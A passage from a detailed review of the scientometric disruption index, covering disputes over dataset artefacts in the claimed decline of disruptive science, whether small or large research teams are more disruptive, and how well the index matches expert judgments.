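The reply's model also may not fully remove the effect of reference lists. Its first version assumes that D changes steadily with the logarithm of list length, and the second allows one bend in the curve. If the true relationship falls steeply and then goes flat, as Huang and Xie report, some of the effect of long lists could still show up as an effect of large teams. When Huang and Xie equalised list lengths by deleting references at random, they found that disruption rises with team size, even with 30 years of citations.

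### Whether science is becoming less disruptive

The same weakness in the same index is at issue in a larger public dispute. Park, Leahey and Funk (2023), in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*, analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. They found that average disruption had fallen over several decades in both, and concluded that changes in citation practices were unlikely to be the cause. Newspapers around the world reported the result, and it was raised in US congressional hearings. Macher, Rutzer and Weder (2023), in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, quote the passage on citation practices before challenging the finding for patents.

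*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst, Algaba and colleagues, 2024) challenged the result for papers. It looked at records with no references, which get the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites them. The charts in the 2023 study did not show these records because a fault in the plotting software silently dropped the highest values. The missing bars contained 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents, all of which were still included in the averages over time.

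Holst and his co-authors checked 100 such papers and 100 such patents by hand and found that 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents did list references in the original document, which the database had failed to record. These gaps were more common in older records, which made early science look more disruptive than it was. When the researchers removed the works with a score of 1, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank substantially for patents.

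Petersen and his co-authors, summarising later work by Macher and colleagues, describe a further problem with the patent data. A database that starts in a given year omits references to earlier patents, so its first patents appear to cite very little. Adding the missing references greatly reduced the decline.

The critique of the 2023 paper took almost three years to appear in *Nature*. On 12 August 2026 the journal published it under a more cautious title, *Dataset artefacts can partially drive the measured decline in disruption*, together with a reply by Park, Leahey and Funk.

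Park, Leahey and Funk make a longer version of their case in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025). They use the critics' own regression, which gives papers without references a separate term. On the original Web of Science data, disruption still fell by 0.082 for papers between 1945 and 2010. This decline is nearly as large as the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). For patents, disruption fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

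Park and his co-authors also criticize the critics' data. Holst and his co-authors did much of their work with SciSciNet, because the Web of Science is not open. Park and his co-authors matched the SciSciNet records to another database and found that 20% of the matched works were not research. They included editorials, obituaries, book reviews, 456 *For Dummies* guides and the *Captain Underpants* children's books. Such works legitimately have no references. They made up 40% of the sample in 1945 and 8% in 2010, so their decline could produce the trend that the critics blamed on faulty records. Of the 100 papers that the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in the Web of Science, which recorded the references correctly for 45 of them.

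This considerably weakens the hand check as evidence about the original study. It does not answer the critics' finding that the decline for papers also nearly disappears in the Web of Science data when the works that score 1 are removed. Park and his co-authors argue that some of those works deserve their score because founding papers sometimes cite nothing, as with Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's 1935 paper on quantum entanglement. But such papers are rare, and nobody has shown that they make up a large part of the 972,161.

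The two sides disagree even about what the critics' regression shows for the Web of Science. The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all* reports that the critics tried to reconstruct the original data and that Funk says they did it improperly. Licensing terms prevented Park and his co-authors from publishing the records of individual papers, so outsiders cannot easily check who is right.

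Each side has conceded something. Park and his co-authors accept that the plotting error was real, though they say it affected only two panels of one chart and none of the analysis. The critics' results always showed that part of the patent decline remained. Vincent Ginis, who led their work, says that correcting the errors removes "almost the entire decline", but adds in a Vrije Universiteit Brussel statement that this does not show science is becoming more groundbreaking.

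Other studies mostly point to a decline, but it is hard to say how much their number should count. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), a team that includes Park, Leahey and Funk, list 105 studies in *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, and a large majority report a decline. They collected studies that cite any of four well-known papers on the index, and most use citation data, so many may share the same faults. The studies that don't use citations are more informative. One analyzes the text of US patents, and others measure similarity between car models or recordings of Brazilian forró music. The list also includes exceptions, such as a study that found disruption in AI research rising after 2014.

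The same inventory criticises the sample of 7.8 million articles that Petersen and his co-authors used in their regression. The sample starts in 1995, after the steepest part of the reported fall, and leaves out papers with fewer than 10 references or more than 1,000 citations, which may include some of the most disruptive work. The criticism also applies to the team-size result, which came from the same sample.

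### What the dispute means for team size

Team growth appears to explain little of the decline in disruption, although the inventory includes studies that propose it as a cause. The 2017 preprint of the team-size study found that each added author lowered D by at most 0.00027. The average science paper gained about 1.6 authors between 1955 and 2000, which would lower the average score by at most about 0.0004, or roughly half a percent of the 0.082 decline that Park and his co-authors report. The two estimates come from different samples and citation windows, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Large teams could therefore be less disruptive even if science as a whole has not become less so, and any overall decline could have little to do with teams.

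The quality of the records matters much more for the team-size result. Solo authors write many of the letters, comments and other short pieces with few or no references, which can easily get very high scores. The 2019 study found solo authors 72% more likely to write one of the 5% most disruptive papers. In the Web of Science sample that Park and his co-authors used, 4.3% of papers had a score of exactly 1, so those papers would make up most of the top 5%. A fair comparison of small and large teams at the top of the scale has to remove records without references and compare papers with reference lists of similar length.

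## A rival index that finds large teams more disruptive

Junming Huang and Yu Xie of Princeton University concluded in October 2026 that larger teams are more disruptive. When they equalised the length of reference lists across team sizes, disruption rose with team size instead of falling. They then replaced the disruption index with one of their own, and larger teams again scored higher. Later that month Lingfei Wu, the first author of the 2019 study, and two co-authors replied that the new index mislabels developmental work as disruptive.

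Huang and Xie start from the puzzle of why large teams write so many celebrated papers if they rarely disrupt. In their data, Nobel-winning papers have 6.45 authors on average, while other papers from the same decade and broad domain have 2.22. The averages may exaggerate the gap, since a single paper with a thousand authors would add two to the average of a set of 500. A large team can also win a prize for developing an old idea, and much of the dispute is about that possibility.

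### Equalising the reference lists

Huang and Xie used 47 million OpenAlex papers published before 2020 and cited at least once. They took their ordinary disruption index scores from SciSciNet, whose team overlaps with that of the 2019 study, so the baseline does not depend on Huang and Xie's own code.

On these scores, disruption falls as teams grow, as in the 2019 results. Huang and Xie also recomputed the index with citation windows of 2, 5, 10, 20 and 30 years and with no limit, and average disruption fell with team size every time. Window length determined the sign of the team-size effect in the regressions that Lin and colleagues ran in 2025, but it does not change the direction of the trend in these raw averages.

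The curves include only papers with at least one citation, a requirement that excludes solo papers most often. In the OpenAlex records, 39% of solo papers have no citations, against 14.5% of papers with ten or more authors.

Huang and Xie equalised the length of reference lists by using solo papers as the target, because solo authors write the largest share of papers with short lists. For every larger team size, they deleted references at random until the distribution of list lengths matched that of the solo papers. They then recalculated the index on the altered citation network and averaged the results of 12 random runs. After this adjustment, disruption rose with team size at every citation window. The main test covers papers from before 1990, which are old enough for a 30-year window. Later papers with shorter windows gave similar results.

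Huang and Xie call this a diagnostic and not a causal test, because deleting a reference changes which predecessors the paper appears to have as well as the length of its list. In the earlier worked example, the focal paper has 100 citations and three references, which have 1,000, 10 and 4 citations of their own, and its D is −0.06. If the random deletion removes the reference with 1,000 citations, most of the papers that cited the two together now seem to cite the focal paper alone, and D rises to about 0.8. If it removes either of the others, D hardly changes.

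This creates a bias in favour of large teams. Solo papers keep all their references, while papers by larger teams lose some, including some that later authors cite together with those papers. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references raises scores, so they do not compare score levels before and after deletion. But the same problem affects the comparison between team sizes after deletion, since only the teams lost references. The exercise shows that the sign of the relationship is sensitive to reference lists, but not how disruptive large teams would look if they had chosen to write shorter lists.

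Larger teams cite more references overall, but the pattern also varies by decade. Solo papers had the longest reference lists on average from the 1970s to the 1990s. In the 1980s, for example, they averaged 24.7 references, against 20.5 for papers by five authors. Papers with ten or more authors had the longest lists in the 2000s and 2010s, averaging 43.1 references in the 2010s against 35.8 for solo papers. These averages can mislead, because solo authors write many papers with very short lists and probably also a good share of those with very long ones, such as reviews. The short lists matter more, because Huang and Xie find that D changes fastest when lists are short.

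### Scoring a paper against one reference at a time

Deletion alters the data, so Huang and Xie also changed the formula. Their one-reference index, or oneD (they write it 1D), applies the disruption formula to the focal paper and a single reference, repeats this for every reference, and averages the scores:

oneD = average over all references r of (NF − NB) / (NF + NB + NR)

where, for each reference r:

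- NF is the number of later papers that cite the focal paper but not r.
- NB is the number that cite both.
- NR is the number that cite r but not the focal paper.

In the worked example, 80 of the 1,000 papers that cite the most famous reference also cite the focal paper. The numbers for the other two references are 5 of 10 and 2 of 4.

| Citations to the reference | NF | NB | NR | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
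| 1,000 | 20 | 80 | 920 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 95 | 5 | 5 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 98 | 2 | 2 | 0.94 |

The average is 0.58, so a paper that is mildly developmental on the ordinary index is strongly disruptive on the new one. To save computing time, Huang and Xie draw 30 references at random from each paper's list, with repeats allowed, and average their scores, which gives results very close to the full average.

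*Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) had already used the pairwise score, with a five-year citation window, to measure how far later authors use a paper independently of another paper it cites. Huang and Xie averaged these scores into a single number for each paper.

This average weights every reference equally. Huang and Xie call it "uniform 1D" and use it for all their results. If each reference were weighted in proportion to its citations, the example would score about −0.05, almost the same as D. Nearly all of the gap between 0.58 and −0.06 therefore comes from weighting a reference with four citations the same as one with a thousand.

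Equal voting removes the problem that Huang and Xie set out to fix. In the ordinary index, each added reference brings its own citers into one shared denominator and pulls the score towards zero. In oneD, each added reference gets a separate score, but that score still changes the average, as two additions to the example's list show.

| Change to the example's reference list | D | oneD |
|---|---|---|
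| None | −0.06 | 0.58 |
| Add a methods paper that 2,000 other papers cite | −0.02 | 0.45 |
| Add an obscure paper with four citations, two of them from papers that also cite the focal paper | −0.06 | 0.67 |

Citing a well-known paper moves both scores towards zero, while citing an obscure one raises oneD without changing D. Authors could therefore make their papers look more disruptive on oneD by citing more obscure work.

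The average oneD score rises from 0.19 for solo papers to 0.25 for papers with ten or more authors. It rises with team size in health, life, physical and social sciences, in every decade from the 1950s to the 2010s, and at every citation window. Huang and Xie limit their conclusion to scientific publications, so it does not cover the patents and software in the 2019 study.

The size of the rise is uncertain. A difference of 0.06 is about two fifths of the standard deviation among papers (0.152). But in the supplement, Huang and Xie put the rise from solo papers to the largest teams at 0.019, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and they do not explain the discrepancy.

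Huang and Xie also report that average oneD rises with the number of references over much of the range. They attribute this to the kinds of work that long reference lists contain, and claim only to have removed the mechanical penalty for citing more. Large teams have mostly cited more in recent decades, which may explain some of their higher oneD scores. Huang and Xie equalised list lengths for D but not for oneD, so how much it explains is unknown.

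### Prize-winning papers as a test

To validate the new index, Huang and Xie checked whether it gives high scores to papers that experts had already singled out as breakthroughs. They collected six lists of such papers. Three contain the papers behind the Nobel Prizes, the Turing Award in computing and the Lasker Awards in biomedicine. The other three contain milestone papers from the *Physical Review* journals, papers linked to *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year, and winners of "test of time" awards, which computer science conferences give to older papers that proved influential. After removing papers that lacked the necessary data, they compared the remaining 1,469 entries with about 41 million ordinary papers.

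The AUC, short for "area under the curve", summarises each comparison as the chance that a randomly chosen breakthrough paper scores higher than a randomly chosen ordinary paper. An AUC of 1 means that every breakthrough outscores every ordinary paper, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Below 0.5, the index tends to rank breakthroughs under ordinary papers.

| List | Papers | AUC of D | AUC of oneD | AUC of number of references |
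|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing Award | 38 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| Nobel Prize | 468 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Lasker Awards | 99 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Test of time awards | 276 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| *Physical Review* milestones | 270 | 0.40 | 0.98 | 0.52 |
| *Science* Breakthrough of the Year | 318 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The new index does far better on every list. The last column shows that the number of references separates the papers poorly and not always in the same direction, so oneD is not simply a reference count.

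Huang and Xie did not run the same check with citation counts, which are a much more likely explanation. In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) examined 302 Nobel papers in the Web of Science. They predicted whether a paper had won from its citations, its percentile on D, and their own measure, which compares the works a paper draws on with the works that follow it. Each one-unit rise in the logarithm of the citation count multiplied the odds of a Nobel Prize by 5.55. D did not improve the prediction once they had accounted for citations and their own measure.

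OneD depends heavily on how many citations the focal paper has. Suppose ten papers cite one of its references, and no paper cites both that reference and the focal paper. The focal paper scores 0.5 against that reference if it has 10 citations and 0.91 if it has 100. Prize-winning papers have far more citations than ordinary ones and would score high on oneD for that reason alone. Papers by larger teams also receive more citations on average, which could produce at least part of the rise in oneD with team size.

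### The reply from the 2019 study's side

In their October 2026 reply, Lin and colleagues focus on the 1995 report of Bose-Einstein condensation in sodium, which Wu and colleagues used in 2019 as their model of developmental work. In the reply's data, the report has a D of −0.55 and a oneD of 0.61. Later physicists nearly always cite it together with its predecessors, so it is hard to see what it displaced.

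The two indices can disagree this sharply because D treats a paper's references as a group and oneD treats them separately. For example, a paper might have 100 citations and ten references. Nine of the 100 citing papers also cite the first reference, a different nine cite the second, and so on. For each reference, a different set of 21 papers cites it without citing the focal paper. Since 90 of the 100 citing papers also cite a reference, D is (10 − 90) / (10 + 90 + 210), or −0.26. But 91 of the 100 do not cite any given reference, so each pairwise score is (91 − 9) / (91 + 9 + 21), or 0.68, and oneD is also 0.68. A paper can therefore appear to displace each of its predecessors even when most of the papers citing it also cite one of them.

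Lin and colleagues also prove that a reference with fewer than half as many citations as the focal paper can never give a negative score, because the papers that cite both works cannot outnumber those that cite the reference. If the focal paper has 100 citations and the reference has 40, at most 40 papers can cite both, which leaves at least 60 that cite only the focal paper. Even if every paper that cited the reference also cited the focal paper, the score would be (60 − 40) / 100, or 0.20, and OneD would classify the focal paper as disruptive relative to that reference.

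Nobel-winning papers usually have so many citations that most of their references probably fall below this threshold. In the reply's sample, D classifies 107 Nobel papers, about a fifth of the total, as developmental, and 106 of these have a positive oneD. The problem could be larger, since *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* reports that most Nobel papers have a negative D, even though their average is among the top 2.3% of papers. The 2019 average of 0.10 for 877 Nobel papers is compatible with this, because a few very high scores can raise the average of a mostly negative group.

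This undermines the prize lists as a test of disruption. If some prizes reward the completion of an old programme, a good index should give those papers low scores, and Huang and Xie's test would count each low score as a mistake. Lin and colleagues show the difficulty by using the absolute value of D, which measures only how far a paper is from zero in either direction. It separates Nobel papers from ordinary ones with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for D itself. An index that cannot distinguish disrupting from developing work therefore does better on the test than one designed to do so. The same reasoning may explain D's AUC of 0.26 on the *Science* list, since breakthroughs that mostly confirm or extend earlier work would rank below ordinary papers, as the index is designed to do.

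OneD still does better than the absolute value, with an AUC of 0.97 in the reply's data. That margin could reflect something real about breakthroughs or just how often they are cited, and Huang and Xie could find out which by adding citation counts to their table. A better test would include both papers that experts had labelled developmental and papers they had labelled disruptive, as some surveys have done.

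Giving each reference an equal vote remains defensible despite the reply. In the ordinary index, D, one very popular reference can decide almost the whole score, even if it is a statistics textbook cited in passing. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, argue that this is correct because a paper's most cited reference is usually the earlier answer to the same question. They have some evidence for strongly disruptive papers. Among 49,077 papers with more than 100 citations and a D above 0.2, 52% shared a field with their most cited reference, against 1.4% expected by chance. That is good support for papers at the top of the scale, although for nearly half of them the most cited reference came from another field. D is misleading when the most cited reference is incidental, while oneD is misleading when a paper builds mainly on one earlier work and cites thirty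 others for minor reasons. Avoiding both errors would require information about why each work was cited.

### Whether D depends on list length

The two groups also disagree about whether D falls as reference lists grow. Huang and Xie find that average D drops steeply, while Lin and colleagues find no systematic trend among journal articles with the same team size.

Holding team size constant cannot explain the disagreement, because Huang and Xie found almost the same curve shape for each team size. The shape also held within each decade from the 1970s to the 2010s. The kinds of publication sampled are a more likely cause. Only Lin and colleagues limited their sample to journal articles, and any editorials and comments in Huang and Xie's sample would make the left end of the curve steeper.

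The scale of the scores may matter too. The entire fall in Huang and Xie's own calculation is 0.0165, which is very large compared with the typical paper's score of about −0.0001 but would be barely visible on a chart that runs from −1 to 1.

Huang and Xie's best evidence for a mechanical effect comes from ten artificial citation networks. They shuffled the links between papers at random, which kept each paper's number of references and citations almost exactly the same but removed the pattern of who cited whom. Average D still fell by 0.0141, about 85% of the fall in the real network. Lin and colleagues would have to explain why this effect does not appear in journal articles. But in the shuffled networks D approached zero from above and never turned negative, because almost no later paper cited both a focal paper and one of its references. Longer reference lists can therefore make disruptive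 papers look neutral without any real difference in their influence. The claim that large teams develop existing ideas depends on negative scores, which require later authors to cite a paper together with its references.

Wu's group has also been less categorical about list length in the past. In *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, Lin, Li and Wu showed that D does not vary with list length once two other quantities are fixed: the score from a paper's citers alone, and the ratio of its most cited reference's citations to its own. Those two quantities almost determine D by arithmetic, so list length could have little further effect. Lin, Li and Wu also advised comparing groups of papers by the sign of D, not its average, to reduce the influence of list length, which implies that it has some influence.

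If disruption scores do depend on reference-list length in journal articles, the average scores in the 2019 study combine the effects of list length and team size, and the critics are right to distrust them. If there is no such dependence, something else caused the reversal after deletion, and an obvious candidate is the bias from removing only the larger teams' references. Lin and colleagues do not discuss the deletion test in their reply. Anyone could find out which is true by redrawing Huang and Xie's curve for journal articles alone with OpenAlex's open data.

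In the reply's comparison at fixed list length, larger teams were more likely to write strongly developmental papers. This comparison avoids the dispute, but its result could still be consistent with Huang and Xie's. Papers with many citations tend to score further from zero in both directions, and large teams get more citations. Large teams could therefore write more of the most developmental papers and more of the most disruptive ones, while solo authors' papers score closer to zero.

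Huang and Xie posted a revised version on 29 October, eight days after the reply. They thank Wu for comments but do not cite the reply, and they still include no comparison with citation counts. They do accept that prizes can reflect influence, importance or award conventions as well as disruption. Neither group has reported how often small and large teams write papers in the most disruptive 5% when the papers' reference lists are equally long, although both have the data.

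## How large the effect is and whether the index measures disruption

A third position in the dispute is that small teams are more disruptive than large ones, but by too little to matter. Christian Leibel and Lutz Bornmann argued for it in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025), after running both sides' models, and hundreds of variations on them, on the same papers.

### Running every defensible model

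Any statistical study involves choices that researchers could reasonably make differently, such as how long to count citations or which variables to hold constant. Researchers usually report one model and a few checks on it. In a multiverse analysis, they run a model for every combination of defensible choices and compare the results. If nearly all the models give similar results, the finding does not depend on one researcher's preferences; otherwise, researchers can see which choices change the results.

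Leibel and Bornmann varied the choices on which the 2019 study and its critics, Petersen and his co-authors, had differed, as well as the definition of the index. They ran 320 models, covering every combination of five versions of the index, four citation windows and four yes-or-no choices: whether to hold citation counts constant, whether to hold the number of references constant, whether to drop papers with extremely high numbers of citations or references, and whether to use author fixed effects.

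The five versions differ in how many of the focal paper's references a later paper must cite to count in NB, the group that lowers the score. The standard index requires one, and the strictest version, DI5, requires five. Bornmann, Devarakonda and colleagues (2019) proposed DI5 in *Do disruption index indicators measure what they propose to measure?* because later authors often cite one or two famous works out of habit. DI5 works poorly for papers with short reference lists. The focal paper in the earlier worked example has only three references, so no later paper can cite five of them. NB falls to zero, and the score rises from −0.06 to 0.02 for purely arithmetical reasons.

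To avoid that problem and the gaps in citation databases, Leibel and Bornmann selected papers strictly. They started with 8.6 million Web of Science publications from 2000 to 2005 and kept the 187,103 whose references were all in the database. They then dropped papers with no citations or fewer than ten references, and authors with only one paper in the sample, which left 108,322 papers.

The two original models still gave opposite results on these papers. Each added author lowered the score by 0.024 standard deviations in the 2019 study's model and raised it by 0.006 in the critics' model. Of all 320 models, 222 gave a statistically significant negative effect, 38 a significant positive one and 60 no clear effect. The table lists how much each choice moved the estimate on average.

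| Choice | Average change in the estimated effect of one added author, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Use DI5 instead of the standard index | +0.0077 |
| Use author fixed effects | −0.0075 |
| Hold citation counts constant | +0.0049 |
| Count all citations up to 2023 instead of five years | +0.0017 |
| Hold the number of references constant | +0.0013 |
| Drop papers with extreme numbers of citations or references | +0.0007 |

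Much of the public argument has been about reference lists and citation windows, but neither mattered much here. The sample may explain the small effect of reference lists, since it has no papers with fewer than ten references, where list length changes scores most. It is harder to explain why longer citation windows moved the estimate slightly upwards, when Lin, Li and Wu had found that they turned the relationship negative. These estimates are averages across all five versions of the index, so the standard version could still show a reversal.

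Leibel and Bornmann then removed the models they considered unsound. They kept only models that held citation counts constant and included author fixed effects, because unusually creative people may prefer small teams. They also dropped the five-year window as too short for small teams' work to gain recognition. Of the 60 models left, 58 gave a significant negative effect and none gave a significant positive one. The average effect was −0.009 standard deviations per added author, and the estimates ranged from almost zero to −0.015. The agreement depends on those decisions, since including author fixed effects lowers the estimates and controlling for citation counts raises them.

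### What the effect amounts to

More than three quarters of the papers had between two and seven authors. On the average estimate, a seven-author paper scores about 5% of a standard deviation lower than a two-author paper, and on the largest estimate about 8% lower. The 5% gap is about 0.0006 on the index, which runs from −1 to 1.

For comparison, an author at the 90th percentile for disruption scores 30% of a standard deviation above the median author. That gap is probably overstated, because the sample has only about three papers per author and some authors will look unusually disruptive by chance. Even if the true gap were half as large, it would be three times the gap between teams of two and seven.

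Leibel and Bornmann's average corresponds to a fall of about 0.00012 in the score per added author. The original researchers' 2017 preprint found a similar fall, 0.00018, when it compared papers by the same author. The effect looked much larger in their 2019 study because its charts used percentiles. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that small and large teams contribute about equally to disruptive and developmental work, and that the difference has doubtful relevance for science policy.

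### Confounder or part of the effect

It is also unsettled whether the models should hold the number of references constant. That number is a confounder if it distorts the comparison between team sizes, and a mediator if it is one of the ways in which team size has its effect. Leibel and Bornmann could not decide which it is. They accept that longer reference lists distort scores, but add that someone with a radically new idea may have little to cite. Their example is the 2005 paper in which the physicist Jorge Hirsch proposed the h-index, a measure of a researcher's output. It cited six works and started a new line of research. If small teams have more such ideas, their short lists are part of how they disrupt. Leibel and Bornmann therefore ran the 60 models with and without this control. The highest and lowest estimates both came from models that did not control for references, so this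 choice alone cannot account for the range.

They were more certain about citation counts, which they treated as a confounder and held constant in all 60 models. This is the weaker decision because citations may be partly a result of team size, as in the critics' regressions. In that case, the true effect would be more negative than −0.009. But the effect is small even without this control. The 2019 study's model, which omits it, gives a gap of only 12% of a standard deviation between teams of two and seven.

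### What the sample leaves out

The 108,322 papers are about 1% of the papers in the Web of Science from the same years. Biology and medicine make up 81% of the sample, because the database covers those fields best. Engineering makes up 1%, and the social sciences and humanities hardly appear. No paper in the sample has more than 15 authors. The result may not hold for other fields, and the sample covers only six years of publications.

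The rule that every reference must be in the database may also understate small teams' advantage. The Max Planck Society's copy starts in 1980, so the rule excludes any paper that cites something published earlier, and small teams tend to build on older work. Leibel and Bornmann reasonably accepted a smaller, less representative sample in exchange for cleaner records, but nobody has checked whether that choice changes this result.

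The data are also observational. Author fixed effects remove differences between people but not differences in working conditions. Leibel and Bornmann point out, for example, that large teams are more common in China than elsewhere and that small teams may do well in countries or institutions that support risky research. If so, small teams would score higher because of where they work.

### Whether a small average can hide a large difference

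Science may depend heavily on a few exceptional papers, and average scores are a poor measure of how common those papers are. Suppose that one in 1,000 papers by pairs scores 0.5, one in 2,000 papers by teams of seven does, and every other paper scores zero. Pairs would then produce breakthroughs at twice the rate, but the average scores would differ by only 0.00025, about 2% of a standard deviation in Leibel and Bornmann's data. The average gap of 5% in their data is therefore compatible with a large difference in the rate of breakthroughs, though it is not evidence of one.

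Scores in their sample are spread in this way. The average on the standard index is −0.006 and the standard deviation is 0.014, but the highest score is 0.93, about 68 standard deviations above the average. All 320 models estimate the average effect of an added author, and none compares how often small and large teams reach the top of the scale.

The 2019 study reported that solo authors were much more likely than teams of five to write highly disruptive papers, but records with missing references probably inflated the difference. Leibel and Bornmann could repeat the comparison without that problem because their sample has complete references, but it might contain too few top-scoring papers to settle the matter. When Bornmann and colleagues scored papers from *Nature* and *Science*, few high scores remained after they removed papers with too few references, citations or indexed sources.

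Such a count would be useful only if high scores identify breakthroughs. Leibel and Bornmann assumed, without examining the question, that at least some versions of the index are valid. A lot of random error in the scores would widen their spread and make any real effect look smaller when measured in standard deviations.

### Comparing the index with experts

The most favourable test of the index comes from its main defenders. In 2019 Wu and his co-authors asked scholars from ten research institutions in five countries to name papers that had disrupted or consolidated their fields. Twenty scholars gave 190 responses, which Lin and colleagues re-analysed in 2025. The papers the scholars called disruptive had an average score of 0.21, in the top 1% of all papers, and those they called consolidating averaged −0.011, in the bottom 13%. A randomly chosen disruptive nomination scored higher than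 a randomly chosen consolidating one 83% of the time.

This test has an advantage over lists of prize-winning papers, because respondents named both kinds of paper. But there were only 20 respondents, and the researchers had shown them two examples that the index separates very clearly, the 1987 paper on self-organized criticality and the 1995 paper on Bose-Einstein condensation. Respondents also tended to name famous papers, such as Turing's 1937 paper on computable numbers. The index may work well for classics but poorly for the ordinary papers that make up almost all the data on team size.

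The evidence from physics is more mixed. *Convergent validity of several indicators measuring disruptiveness with milestone assignments* (Bornmann and Tekles, 2020) compares 39 papers from 1980 to 2002 that the editors of *Physical Review Letters* chose as milestones with the rest of the 44,812 articles the journal published in those years. With publication year, citations and several other features held constant, milestone papers scored 0.12 higher than other papers on the standard index (about 0.9 standard deviations) and 0.23 higher on DI5 (about 1.7 standard deviations).

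Plain citation counts distinguished the milestone papers from other papers better than either version of the index. The milestones typically had about 40 times as many citations, and most were above the 99th percentile. The editors chose the milestones with at least ten years of hindsight and may have looked at citations. Some milestones had negative scores on the standard index, which is reasonable if the editors also honoured work that completed an existing line of research.

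In biomedicine, the index barely matched expert judgments. F1000Prime was a service where specialists recommended papers and labelled them, for example as "new finding" or "confirmation". Bornmann and colleagues examined 120,179 of these papers, expecting higher disruption scores for four labels that indicate newness and lower scores for four that do not. The standard index met this expectation for five of the eight labels and the DI5 variant for six, compared with about four expected by chance.

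Specialists more often labelled papers with higher scores on the standard index "technical advance", but slightly less often labelled them "new finding". They were also more likely to call these papers good for teaching, which has nothing to do with novelty. The labels are an imperfect test of the index, because a paper can report something new without displacing anything. Leibel and Bornmann add that experts may be biased against highly novel work.

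Asking scientists about their own papers gave the least favourable result for the index. *Is groundbreaking research disruptive?*, by Leibel, Tekles and colleagues, used a 2022 survey in which researchers in Norway identified which of their own papers they considered groundbreaking. It covered 1,214 papers by 459 researchers, who called 27% of the papers groundbreaking. The groundbreaking papers scored slightly lower on the standard index than the same researchers' other papers. There was no clear difference on DI5, and both versions of the index did worse among papers with the most complete citation records.

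Several features of the survey could explain this. The papers dated from 2015 to 2018 and had only five years of citations, which may be too few. Respondents judged their own work, and the survey did not define "groundbreaking". They mostly used the word for papers they rated as both important and original, and a paper can be both without making earlier work obsolete.

This last point may explain much of the mixed evidence. Leibel and colleagues cite an analysis by Wuestman, Hoekman and Frenken of 335 articles behind *Science* magazine's Breakthrough of the Year. In 77% of them, researchers answered a known question in line with existing theory, and only 11% challenged the existing literature. If the index detects only work that displaces earlier work, it should miss most breakthroughs. Lin and colleagues now describe it as a measure of "relative" innovation, meaning how far a paper replaces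 an earlier answer to the same question. Under this narrower definition, the Norwegian result is no longer a failure of the index, but higher scores for small teams would not mean that they make more breakthroughs.

### Papers that score high or low for the wrong reasons

Some high scores do not reflect displacement either. In the F1000Prime data, the most disruptive paper on the standard index was "Cancer statistics, 2010", with a score of 0.68. It belongs to an annual series of figures on cancer cases and deaths. Later authors cite the report for its numbers and have no reason to cite its references, so it scores like a paper that replaced its predecessors.

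Simultaneous discoveries cause the opposite error. In November 1974 two teams announced the same new particle, now called the J/psi, in the same issue of *Physical Review Letters*, and each paper cited the other. It was one of the decade's main discoveries in physics. Later physicists usually cite both papers, so each appears to build on the other without replacing it. According to R&D World, the mutual citation put both papers in the bottom 1% of disruption scores, when they would otherwise have ranked in the top 1–4%.

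Larrègue and Gingras (2026), in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, go further and reject the index altogether. They argue that people cite for many reasons, so a change in who cites what is only a bibliographic change. A paper with three citations can score 0.33 if two of the citing papers ignore its references and one cites them. This is correct, but only if no other later paper cites any of those references, which is rare for papers with reference lists of normal length. Many researchers now require minimum numbers of references and citations, which removes most such cases.

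Their comparison of countries is more damaging. They re-examined the data behind a 2026 article in *Science*, whose authors included Lin and Wu, that linked older scientific workforces to less disruption. Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of papers scoring above zero. India ranked 26th (34.3%) and China 66th (26.9%). The article had discussed China and India as examples of young, disruptive workforces and had not mentioned Iraq or Nigeria.

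Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in small or poorly funded research systems cite differently, perhaps replacing widely cited foreign works with local ones. Gaps in the database, which raise disruption scores, could have the same effect. Either way, the index ranked groups partly by their citation habits. Small and large teams also cite differently, so the same problem could affect comparisons between them. It would be hard to notice there because nobody has a strong expectation about which size of team should score higher.

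### A survey of immunologists

A new survey is meant to test the index on the kind of work it is supposed to detect. Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2026) published the plan in *Revolutionary discoveries and the disruption index* on 27 October 2026, before collecting the answers, so that they cannot adjust the analysis to suit the results. They have not yet reported results.

The planned survey targets 18,256 authors with at least 30 publications in immunology and related fields between 2005 and 2024. The researchers have email addresses for nearly all of them and expect about 2.8% to complete the survey, or roughly 500 people. Respondents first read a short account of how the discovery of isotopes and atomic numbers revolutionized chemistry by changing the definition of an element. They then name a revolutionary discovery in immunology and the paper or papers behind it, and rate seven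 statements about it on a ten-point scale, such as whether scientists had become disappointed with the old approach.

The researchers will test whether the nominated papers score higher on the standard index and DI5 than immunology papers in general. They will control for the number of references and citations, which earlier tests often did not, and leave out methods papers that many fields use. One such paper, published in 1951, describes a method for measuring protein and has more than 355,000 citations.

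Bornmann and colleagues say that strong agreement would support the index. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because scientists may keep citing a displaced theory for comparison, which lowers the score of the paper that replaced it. The survey also cannot test whether the index recognises developmental work, because respondents name only revolutionary papers, and half of the claim about large teams depends on developmental work. The scores will also use a five-year citation window, which Leibel and Bornmann dropped from their own multiverse analysis as too short.

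## Unusual combinations of earlier work and high impact

Calculating a paper's disruption score requires years of later citations. Another family of measures uses the paper's reference list instead, so it works on the day of publication. These measures build on an idea that economists trace to Joseph Schumpeter, that new things are mostly new combinations of existing ones. On that view, a paper has probably tried something unusual if it cites two bodies of work that researchers rarely cite together.

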